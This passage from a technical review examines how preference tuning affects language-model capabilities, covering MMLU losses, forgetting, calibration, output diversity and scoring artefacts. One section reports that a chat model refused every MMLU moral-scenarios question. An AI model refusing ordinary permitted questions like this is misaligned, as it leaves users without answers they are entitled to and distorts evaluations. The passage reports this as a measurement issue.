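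MMLU scores fell less than scores on most of the other tests. After full training on the harmless data, Llama lost 3.1 points on MMLU, 6.4 on IFEval and 8.3 on GSM8K. A five-test average can also mislead, by overstating the loss when one score drops sharply. In the run on a random 5% of the helpful data, Llama lost 2.09 points on average, but 1.46 of these came from HumanEval, where it solved 12 fewer of 164 problems. Its MMLU score fell by 0.56 points.

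Using 5% of the data for the same number of epochs also means 5% of the updates, about 50 instead of about 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer pairs from that of shorter training. Stopping the full run after 50 updates might have preserved as much capability.

The choice of pairs can also cancel the benefit of training on fewer. Kim and colleagues ran Selective DPO, the method described earlier that prefers easy pairs, again using 5% of the pairs. On the harmless data, Llama lost 5.41 points on average, as much as with full training, and 3.92 points on MMLU, more than with full training. The number of updates was the same as with the random 5%, so the difference must come from the pairs. Easy pairs are plausibly ones that the starting checkpoint already ranks correctly. According to the gradient argument, such pairs cause drift without teaching much, though here they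 did raise the preference score by 10.5.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the choice of pairs more cleanly. Kim and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF pairs by one risk factor at a time, cut them into five equal groups, and trained a separate Llama on each. The strength of the starting checkpoint's opinion mattered most. The capability loss was 0.08 points for the group with the weakest opinions and 3.48 for the group with the strongest, which also produced the smallest preference gain. When the pairs were sorted by difference in length, the loss ranged from 0.38 to 2.19 points. Sorting by shared vocabulary produced no trend in capability loss, which is evidence against the idea that overlapping vocabulary makes the updates interfere with general abilities, though shared vocabulary did predict a smaller preference gain.

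In this work, "preference gain" means only the increase in the share of held-out pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. Najafi and Fyshe tuned their settings on a similar measure and ended up with models whose answers lost to those of the starting checkpoint. Kim and colleagues ran no preference benchmark, so it is unknown whether judges would prefer BALIGN's models.

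### Training on the model's own answers

DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models, while classic RLHF trains on answers the model has just produced. RLHF might disturb the model's existing capabilities less, because an update on the model's own answers only reweights what it already tends to write.

The most careful study concerns correctness rather than preference. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several of the model's own answers to each prompt against one another. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models at different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and performance on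 six other benchmarks, including MMLU. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and also learns from incorrect ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, caused about as much as SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers rather than on whether training included incorrect ones.

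They trace the difference to how far each method moves the model. Across methods and settings, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting on the other tests. A quadratic curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, measures of parameter change explained only 34% to 58%. These results qualify Kim and colleagues' gradient account, which attributes forgetting to large parameter changes, because the change in the model's behaviour seems to predict forgetting better.

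*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and that fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning reduces forgetting too. But it found a weaker link with KL divergence. The correlation was 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), limiting divergence on current prompts protects old abilities only if the new data resemble the old, because the divergence on an old task's own inputs is what bounds the loss on that task. This is the limitation of the KL penalty noted at the start.

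It is uncertain how much of this carries over to human preferences. In the nearest comparison, Lin and colleagues found that rejection sampling on the model's own answers had a consistently better trade-off than DPO. They call the comparison unfair because they measured benefit by reward, which only rejection sampling optimises directly. Training on a model's own answers also doesn't guarantee that it keeps its capabilities, since InstructGPT was trained this way and still lost 14 points on SQuAD after SFT.

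The type of reward may explain the contrast. When an answer is either right or wrong, the reward can't rise any further once the model always answers correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues prove for a simplified case that training then reaches the model closest to the starting model among those that always succeed. A reward model's score usually has no such limit, so the model being trained can keep raising it by moving further from the starting model, until the KL penalty or the end of training stops it.

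### Is a large loss the same thing as a small one?

With one pass over UltraFeedback, most models in the method comparisons lost less than a point on MMLU. Llama lost about three points when Kim and colleagues trained it more strongly, and some settings ruined a model altogether. If these results all follow the same relationship between training strength and MMLU loss, a developer can expect a small loss to grow with stronger training and shrink with weaker training.

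In much of the evidence, capability falls as tuning moves a model further from its starting point. Reading and translation got steadily worse over the rounds of training in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, and forgetting rose smoothly with divergence in the one by Shenfeld and colleagues. The size of the loss varies between models, however. Under an identical recipe, full training on the harmless data lowered Llama's MMLU score by 3.1 points and Qwen's by 0.5. Without divergence figures for the two, one can't tell whether Qwen changed less or lost less capability for the same amount of change. Capability can also rise at first, as common-sense scores did, so scaling down a large loss is a poor way to predict the effect of gentle training.

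The collapses look like a different process from gradual loss, in which the model loses some capability while its preference score holds or rises. When the KL penalty was too weak in classic RLHF, or $\beta$ was too small for DPO on the 1-billion-parameter model, the reward or win rate fell along with capability. The pretrained Mistral-7B that lost 10.6 points on MMLU after tuning on harmless answers belongs with these cases, since it also won almost no AlpacaEval comparisons. The three-point loss in Llama looks gradual because the model still solved 77% of the GSM8K problems, down from 85%, and ranked held-out pairs better than at the start.

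## Studies that follow single questions and many capabilities

Most of the losses reported so far are differences between two averages. A model's MMLU average can stay the same while the model loses knowledge, if it gains as many right answers as it loses, or while it loses an ability that MMLU doesn't test. A study that recorded the answer to every question found that released chat models miss several percent of the questions their pretrained versions got right, even when the average barely changes. Studies with broader tests have found that answers in other languages, default behaviour, confidence and variety can change much more than knowledge scores do.

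### Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after tuning. It may have given the same answers twice, or it may have lost 80 right answers and gained 80 others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases by comparing the answers question by question. They call the share of questions that go from right to wrong forgetting, $F$, and the share that go from wrong to right backward transfer, $BT$. The change in accuracy is $BT - F$, which is zero in both cases.

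They count this way because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another, even if both are the names of US presidents. That argument is strongest for people who rely on particular answers, such as a company that has tested its product on a fixed set of cases. Someone who only wants to know how often the model will be right on new questions of the same kind can let the gains offset the losses.

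Some flips come from guessing. A model that guesses C correctly before tuning may guess B afterwards without having lost any knowledge. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. For every lucky guess there are then $k-1$ unlucky ones, so in a model with accuracy $a$, luck accounts for right answers on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. They multiply this share before tuning by the error rate after tuning, and subtract the product:

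$$F_{\mathrm{true}} = \max\Big(F - \frac{1-a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\mathrm{post}}),\;0\Big).$$

The correction for backward transfer subtracts the same product, so the difference between the two corrected figures still equals the change in accuracy, unless the floor at zero applies.

The paper's example is a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The paper takes raw forgetting to be 10% and gives the corrected figure as about 6%, but its formula gives 8%. Lucky guesses before tuning make up 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the questions. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.3 gives 2%, which is subtracted from the raw 10%. Raw forgetting also equals the ten-point fall only if no question went from wrong to right.

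The correction is probably too small. It assumes that a question on which the model guessed is no more likely than any other to go wrong later, even though the model doesn't know the answer. In the earlier example, the model knows 60% of the answers and scores 70% by guessing the rest. If tuning doesn't change the model and it guesses again on the second test, three quarters of its lucky answers turn wrong, which is 7.5% of all questions. The formula subtracts only 3%, so 4.5% remains as apparent forgetting.

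### Flips in released instruct models

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks that they sorted into groups. For instruction tuning, they compared the pretrained and "instruct" versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1. The table shows corrected figures for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, as percentages of questions. The last row also includes common sense, logic and language.

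| Group | Forgetting, 3B | Backward transfer, 3B | Forgetting, 32B | Backward transfer, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 11.7 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 | 18.9 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Total | 8.5 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

Total forgetting was 8.5% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 6.7% in the 32-billion-parameter one, and the gains were larger in both. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had 10.8% forgetting and 11.4% backward transfer. Forgetting was highest in the culture group, at 25.3% in Llama, but that group has only two tasks, both from BIG-Bench Hard, one on sports and one on film recommendations. The knowledge group mixes two MMLU subjects with a reading test and an object-counting task.

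The liberal arts row is the most relevant to MMLU because it contains only MMLU subjects, 19 in all, from law to world history. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the average score on these subjects fell by only 0.7 points, but 5.3% of the questions went from right to wrong after subtracting the estimate for chance. At the same rate, about 740 questions across all of MMLU would go from right to wrong, and almost as many would go from wrong to right.

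Guessing could explain part of this because the correction is weak, and so could random decoding, because the models sampled their answers. Another comparison in the study suggests that these effects are fairly small in large models. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, had further reinforcement learning, but its scores hardly differ from those of the model it started from. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training left it largely unchanged. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer 1.4%, compared with 6.7% and 8.2% for instruction tuning. It is an imperfect control, though, because it started from a stronger model, which would need to guess less often.

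A change in the test itself is harder to rule out. On MMLU, the pretrained models saw worked examples and answered directly, while the instruct models saw no examples and reasoned step by step. This difference could turn right answers wrong and wrong answers right, and it probably accounts for some of the gain in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues also point out that a right answer turned wrong may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

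These figures combine the effects of SFT and preference tuning, because the released instruct models went through both. Counting flips from the SFT checkpoint would isolate the effect of preference tuning with the same kind of test. The half-point changes on MMLU reported in earlier sections could reflect a few dozen flipped questions or more than a thousand, and anyone who saved the individual answers could check which.

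### CapTrack: losses outside the knowledge test

Following every MMLU question still misses an ability that no MMLU question requires. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled 28 existing benchmarks to look for such losses, and adapted some of them. They sort the results into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning, and performance in other languages or on reworded questions.
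- WILL covers what it does by default, such as how often it refuses and how long its answers are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool use, citations and commitments made earlier in a conversation.

One study tested seven models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after training on legal or medical data. Its clearest example of uneven effects is the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data. That model's MMLU-Pro score rose by 0.4% and its instruction-following score by 0.7%, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

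These are relative changes, not percentage points. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, a rise of 0.4% is 0.3 points, or three questions in the 1,000 that Thede and colleagues took from MMLU-Pro. If it scores 80% on the multilingual tests, a fall of 16.4% is 13 points. Those tests contain 500 school mathematics problems in ten languages and 500 reading questions in six, so the loss is far too large to be chance. MMLU's questions are all in English, so running more of them wouldn't have revealed it.

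Average drift across the capabilities was −2.43% under DPO and −12.66% under instruction tuning (here, SFT on prompts and answers). In the main runs, the two methods used different amounts of data, and instruction tuning used a learning rate five times as high. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a control that matched the number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size. DPO's drift was −2.71% in that control, so the differences in data and learning rate don't explain its smaller losses.

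The control doesn't show that every version of DPO is this mild. The training settings include a coefficient labelled "RPO α", which in common training software adds a supervised loss on the preferred answer that plain DPO lacks. Meng and colleagues cited evidence that such a term prevents damage to mathematical performance.

DPO's effects were also uneven, despite the small average. Knowledge scores hardly moved, but multilingual scores fell by about 9% in some model families. Llama became 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests, and Qwen became 5.3% worse at using tools. Across the suite, changes in different capabilities were only weakly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of 0.21 between pairs. A stable knowledge score is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a model's behaviour is stable.

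Some of the drift isn't clearly a loss. Shorter answers count as a decline, though many users would welcome them. In one test, Thede and colleagues removed the end of a long prompt, including the question, and measured how often the model still tried to respond. Instruction tuning lowered this rate by 54.9% in the Gemma models, which refused more often. Refusing may be reasonable when the prompt contains no question. An average that combines such changes with accuracy therefore measures how much a model has changed, which only partly reflects how much worse it has become.

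The developers had already instruction-tuned all seven models, and the baseline was the released version of each. The experiment therefore measures how much capability a model loses in a second round of training, when a company adapts it to its own field, rather than how much it lost in the developer's original preference tuning. Training on general data from Tülu 3 instead of legal data led to more forgetting in some capabilities and less in others, so the legal data were not the main cause of the drift.

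DPO also recovered some of the performance lost in instruction tuning. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below the released model's after instruction tuning and 1.7% below it after a further round of DPO.

Neither study found that combining checkpoints reliably removes these losses, which qualifies the favourable results for weight averaging by Lin and colleagues. Thede and colleagues found that merging an instruction-tuned model with the released one reduced forgetting, but also reduced the legal performance the training had added. Harmon and colleagues merged three models with their earlier versions. Even a small share of the earlier weights harmed two of the models, while the third improved slightly. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their checkpoints were further apart than those in successful merges. Lin and colleagues averaged models from before and after preference tuning,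 which usually changes the weights less than large-scale training on code or reasoning does.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Preference tuning can also change the probabilities a model assigns to answer options without changing which option it ranks first. OpenAI saw this in GPT-4, and later work explains why it might happen and measures it in other models.

The explanation follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the ideal tuned model has the odds

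$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1|x)}{\pi_r(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting checkpoint assigns equal probability to two answers, and 60% of people prefer the first. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model reproduces the 60–40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it favours the first answer by about 58 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this problem and notes that developers typically choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At these values, a mild majority preference becomes near-certainty, at least if training runs long enough to approach the ideal solution.

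Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. They measure the result by expected calibration error (ECE). Let $c$ be the probability of the model's chosen option, after rescaling the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to one. Then, in its simplest form,

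$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|P(\text{correct}\mid c) - c\,\big|\,\big].$$

Suppose a model answers 600 questions with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and another 400 with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 points, and their average, weighted by the number of questions, is the expected calibration error (ECE), here 13%. The preference-tuned models that Xiao and colleagues tested had an ECE of 14.2% to 20.1%.

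They reduced this to between 2.4% and 6.5% with further training on questions with known answers. In the fullest version of the method, they group the questions by the model's confidence, calculate its accuracy in each group, and train its confidence towards that accuracy. The models kept or improved their performance, which suggests that most of the overconfidence can be removed without losing knowledge. But training on questions and answers can also teach a model the subject, which could hide a loss of performance caused by calibration itself.

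Temperature scaling takes less work to apply. It flattens all the probabilities by the same rule and leaves accuracy unchanged. In the earlier example, where training squared the probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling would restore them exactly. A log-probability run of MMLU already produces the four probabilities for every question, so anyone who keeps them can calculate the ECE before and after tuning without running the model again.

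*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on identical data, using Qwen3-4B. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse, which suggests that the training objective is a cause. The DPO pairs were unusual, though, because the rejected answer was a random wrong label in classification tasks and an empty string in open questions. A model can widen its preference for any answer over an empty string almost without limit, so the size of the effect may differ with ordinary preference data.

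### Answers that become more alike

The same arithmetic predicts less varied answers. If two synonyms suit a sentence almost equally well and slightly more people prefer one, a strongly tuned model will use that word nearly every time. MMLU, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard can't detect this loss of variety, because each scores only one answer per prompt from the tested model.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 outputs per prompt from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, on 15 tasks. They converted each output to a vector representing its meaning and averaged the distances between outputs for the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity. "Think" models reason before they answer, while "Instruct" models answer directly.

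| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

SFT caused the largest loss in both versions. DPO then removed 23 of the remaining 62 points (37%) in the Instruct version and 4 of the remaining 38 (about a tenth) in the Think version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Two related teacher models wrote all of the Think version's SFT answers, which left little variety for DPO to remove.

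On story prompts, the Think version's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 over the whole of post-training. Word counts would have missed this loss, because the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge model still preferred the Think version's stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but a reader who asked for 16 stories from each would have found the Think version's much more alike.

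Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, which are better removed. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong programs. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the fall remained, and on IFEval, 83% did.

Narrower output reduces the gain from sampling several answers and taking the most common one (majority voting). On GSM8K, voting raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by only 0.4, though the Think model already got 93% right with a single answer and had little room to improve. Two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems allow a fairer comparison. Voting added 7 points for a Think model with its reasoning switched off. It added 15 points for a model that had gone straight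 from pretraining to reinforcement learning and whose correct answers were twice as diverse.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of a model's outputs with that of target texts. The outputs were too similar for some models and datasets and too varied for others, and further fine-tuning brought their variety closer to the target in both cases. A fall in diversity after preference tuning is therefore not a loss if the starting checkpoint was already more varied than its users need.

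## When a lower MMLU score reflects the answer format

A model can score lower on MMLU after preference tuning without having lost knowledge, even if the drop recurs in every run. The tuning may have changed how the model begins its answers, whether it agrees to answer, or how it interprets the prompt. In finished chat models, changing how the answer is read from the output can shift the score by 20 points, whereas most studies report a loss of only a point or two. How much of this shift comes from preference tuning itself is less clear, because most measurements cover only the finished model. Testing the checkpoints from before and after tuning with a second prompt and a second scoring method can often separate a format problem from missing knowledge.

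### When the first token isn't the answer

Log-probability scoring works if the model is about to write an option letter. A chat model may instead start its reply with a word like "Sure", and the most probable of the four letters may then differ from the option it goes on to choose. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes a second problem, in which a reply such as "A possible answer could be C" starts with the token A, so the method records A instead of C.

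In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) told six chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. They then compared the most probable letter at the first token with the option chosen in the written reply, which they identified with a trained classifier.

| Model | Questions where the two disagree (%) | Accuracy by first token (%) | Accuracy by written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
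| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The written answers were more accurate than the first-token answers in every model, by up to 7.4 points. In a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger gap for a Gemma model, which scored 30.2% by first token, not far above guessing, and 50.8% by written answer. Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" first, so the answer letter was the third token.

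Neither study tested the models before preference tuning. If the SFT checkpoint began its answers with a sentence just as often, subtracting one score from the other would largely cancel the error. The error falsely appears as a loss of capability only to the extent that preference tuning makes such openings more common.

Recent evidence is mixed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave three Qwen3 models 240 multiple-choice reading questions. Whenever the researchers could identify a model's written answer, it matched the most probable letter. But Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, found a large gap across 36 instruction-tuned models, most of them recent. Average MMLU accuracy was 39.9% by log-probability, 59.4% when the models had to write only a final answer in a fixed format, and 62.0% when they could reason first. The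 first increase, of 19.5 points, comes from the way of answering, while the further 2.6 points include the benefit of reasoning. The average includes some very small models, and the prompts had no worked examples, so these results probably overstate the problem for a capable model tested in the usual way.

Guo and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. They add up the probabilities of the permitted options' first tokens, which for MMLU would be

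$$\mu = p(\text{A})+p(\text{B})+p(\text{C})+p(\text{D}),$$

and treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. In the physics question used earlier as an example, C had 31% and the other letters 19%, so $\mu$ is exactly 0.5. Their own experiments show how far it can fall. They quoted an exam question to Qwen3-4B and asked it to forecast, from five permitted numbers, how many readers in a hundred would answer correctly. The model started by answering the exam question itself. In one case the five numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion, yet rescaling them to add up to one still produced an ordinary-looking forecast. Across the three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at telling which questions the reader would get right.

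A log-probability run of MMLU already produces the numbers for this check. If accuracy falls after tuning and $\mu$ falls from 0.97 to 0.40, the change of format is an obvious possible cause. The score can still be informative when $\mu$ is low. In another test on MMLU questions, the model gave the words "True" and "False" almost no probability, but the ratio of their probabilities still carried some information about whether the model's answer was correct.

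The remedy is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply, such as "The correct answer is", so that a letter comes next. Guo and colleagues tested nine models on a forecasting task, and the median probability of the permitted options rose above one half in all of them when the prefilled opening suited the task.

### Prompts, templates and the form of the options

Chat models learn from text formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's message from the reply. Testers can apply the template or leave it out. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying it lowered accuracy in all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount. A developer who tests the starting checkpoint without the template and the tuned model with it could therefore mistake the template's effect for a loss of capability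 caused by preference tuning.

Even when a test uses each model's own template, the answer format may still affect the score. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises the chat version of MMLU-Pro in a widely used testing program because it puts "Let's think step by step" in the prompt and leaves no room for the specially marked part of the reply where Qwen 3 models reason. The criticism is plausible, but the paper reports no measurement of how much the score changes.

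Guo and colleagues cite work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2025) in which handling the space before the answer letter differently changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models.

Worked examples can also bias which letter a model chooses. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B Chat opinion questions with a sample question that ended in "Answer: C". Judged by its first token, the model chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when an instruction replaced the sample. The effect is probably smaller in MMLU, because its usual five examples are real questions with real answers.

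A larger choice is whether to score the letters or the full text of the options. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran MMLU both ways in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. To score the text, they left the options out of the prompt and took the model's answer to be the option text it gave the highest probability as a continuation. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% by letter and 60.6% by text. Small models trained on only 210 billion tokens scored 25.9% by letter and 37.5% by text, because they had some of the knowledge but couldn't yet connect an answer to its letter. A 13-billion-parameter model gained that ability suddenly after about 800 billion tokens of training.

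A model can therefore score at chance on standard MMLU even if it has learned some of the answers. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.92 across 70 models, so they rank widely differing models similarly. But if tuning changes a single model's score by one point on one version, the other may not show the same change.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers more often use log-probability scoring for pretrained models, while grading the written answer is standard after post-training. The difference between published scores from before and after post-training can therefore reflect a change in scoring method as well as a change in the model.

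### Refusals

Wang and colleagues found in *My Answer is C* that Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. It therefore failed the whole subject when scored on its written answers. Log-probability scoring ignored the refusals because it takes whichever of the four answer letters is most probable as the model's answer.

Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions on one subject correctly, and that subject makes up 6% of a test. If the model starts refusing all of those questions, its overall score falls by 2.4 points, even though it may still be able to answer the same questions correctly as before. That drop equals the largest MMLU loss from DPO on UltraFeedback in the method comparisons.

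A chatty opening lowers the first-token score but leaves the written answer intact, while a refusal removes the written answer but leaves the first-token score intact. Counting refusals separately shows how much of a drop in the MMLU score they explain. The refusals on MMLU come from a model released in 2023, and later models may refuse less. Even among the Llama 2 models, the refusal rate on opinion questions was over 50% at 7 billion parameters and below 10% at 70 billion.

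### Right answers that a marking program rejects

When a model writes out its answer, a program has to find it in the text. The steep GSM8K fall in Selective DPO on Mistral-7B, described earlier, came partly from failures at this step. The test requires hash signs before the final number, but Gao and colleagues' tuned model often left them out, even though the prompt contained five worked examples.

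Gao and colleagues don't measure how much of the fall comes from the format and how much from discarding mathematical pairs. Keeping more of those pairs helped, but the pairs could improve both reasoning and formatting. Regrading the saved answers with a method more lenient about format would separate the two effects.

They suggest that larger models avoid the problem, since Gemma-2-9B improved slightly on GSM8K after the same treatment, but larger models can also break the answer format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and graded the replies with both a pattern-matching program and a strong language model. The language model agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On mathematics, Llama 3 70B broke the format in more than 60% of its answers, and the program understated its accuracy by 30.4 points, compared with 5 to 12 points for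 the smaller Llama 3 models. An error of 30 points is larger than the 26-point fall in Selective DPO, so format could in principle explain most of that fall.

When a program marks written answers, it can understate a model's accuracy even on multiple-choice tests. Across six such tests, the program understated Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 23.8 points, but Qwen3-4B's by only 3.2 and Gemma 3's hardly at all. The program nearly always found Qwen3-32B's final answer, so its errors came mostly from failing to match that answer to the key. Extra words often cause such failures. A preference-tuned model that writes slightly fuller answers than its starting checkpoint could lose points in the same way.

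On MMLU, the program marked answers the same way as the strong model 88.1% of the time. A small model that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained for the task reached 98.5%, so marking written answers accurately does not require a large model.

A strict format can also lower the score by preventing the model from reasoning before it answers. When the models had to write only the final answer, average GSM8K accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 73.6% when they could reason first. On MMLU the difference was only 2.6 points. If tuning makes a model reason less before it answers, its mathematics score will therefore fall much more than its MMLU score, even if the tuning removes no knowledge.

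### Lost knowledge or a different task?

These cases fit a more general argument by Kotha and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Harmon and colleagues, that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from a prompt rather than erasing its abilities. A question with four options could be an exam item that needs a letter or a customer's request for an explanation. After training on conversations, a model may favour the second reading.

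A simple formula shows the effect on the score. Let $q$ be the share of questions that the model treats as exam items, $A_{\text{exam}}$ its accuracy on those, and $A_{\text{chat}}$ the accuracy that the marking method records on the rest:

$$A = q\,A_{\text{exam}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{chat}}.$$

If $A_{\text{exam}}$ is 70% and $A_{\text{chat}}$ is 30%, a fall in $q$ from 1 to 0.95 lowers the score from 70% to 68%, even though the model has lost no knowledge.

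Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in models that had further pretraining on code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might reply and then continue with program code, which sometimes contained the answer. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

Adding worked examples is therefore the first test. They make the task clear, so if the model has only misread it, the gap between the two checkpoints should shrink. In OpenAI's InstructGPT figures, tabulated earlier, the loss on translation between the SFT and RLHF models fell from 12.7 points without examples to 8.5 with them, so a misread task may explain about a third of it. On SQuAD the loss stayed at 14 points. On DROP it grew from 2.7 points to 8.1 because the examples helped the SFT model more. Without them, both models had scored too low for the difference to show.

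The second test scores both checkpoints by first token and by written answer. If only the first-token score falls, the likely cause is a change in how the reply begins. A fall in the written score alone points to refusals or to errors in the grading program. If both scores fall by a similar amount, lost knowledge is more likely. Both checkpoints should be allowed the same amount of reasoning before answering, or that difference will also affect the written scores.

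Rewording the questions is the third. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured how much each model's answers varied, using entropy. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it spreads its answers evenly over four options. Reordering had the largest effect:

| Model | By first token | By written answer |
|---|---|---|
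| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Much of the apparent forgetting on a single question could be sensitivity to the order of the options. A model that has lost a fact should do worse on the question that tests it in every order and wording, so a model that fails only one version probably still knows the fact.

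Success in these tests is more informative than failure. If a model recovers more correct answers under a new prompt than guessing would produce, it still has the knowledge. If it keeps failing, the knowledge may be gone, or it may take a prompt that nobody has found yet to bring it out. The starting checkpoint also needs to be tested with the new prompt, because a better prompt often raises both scores.

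### Wrong keys, contamination and saturation

MMLU has faults of its own, but most of them do less harm to a before-and-after comparison than to a ranking of models.

Some of its answer keys are wrong, which is why annotators produced the corrected subset MMLU-Redux. Suppose a share $e$ of the keys wrongly mark one of the other three options, and a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, its measured score is

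$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,\frac{1-a}{3}.$$

A one-point fall in $a$ lowers $S$ by $1-\tfrac{4}{3}e$ points. If 6% of the keys are wrong, a true loss of 2 points appears as 1.84. Wrong keys at this rate therefore reduce the measured loss only slightly, although a perfect model would score only 94%.

Contamination means that test questions and their answers were in the training data. Two unrelated models may have seen different numbers of them, which makes their scores hard to compare. A starting checkpoint and its tuned version share the same pretraining, so much of the advantage cancels, but contamination can still distort the difference in either direction. Tuning may leave memorised answers intact while weakening less familiar knowledge, which hides a loss. Or it may disrupt recall of the memorised wording and lower the score, even though the model does as well as before on new questions. Comparing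 both checkpoints on reworded questions also helps here. If a memorised answer key is wrong, a tuned model that gives a better answer is marked incorrect.

A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, near the 90% or so that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. If two models score 90.0% and 90.3%, errors in the answer key and details of the prompt could easily explain which one ranks higher.

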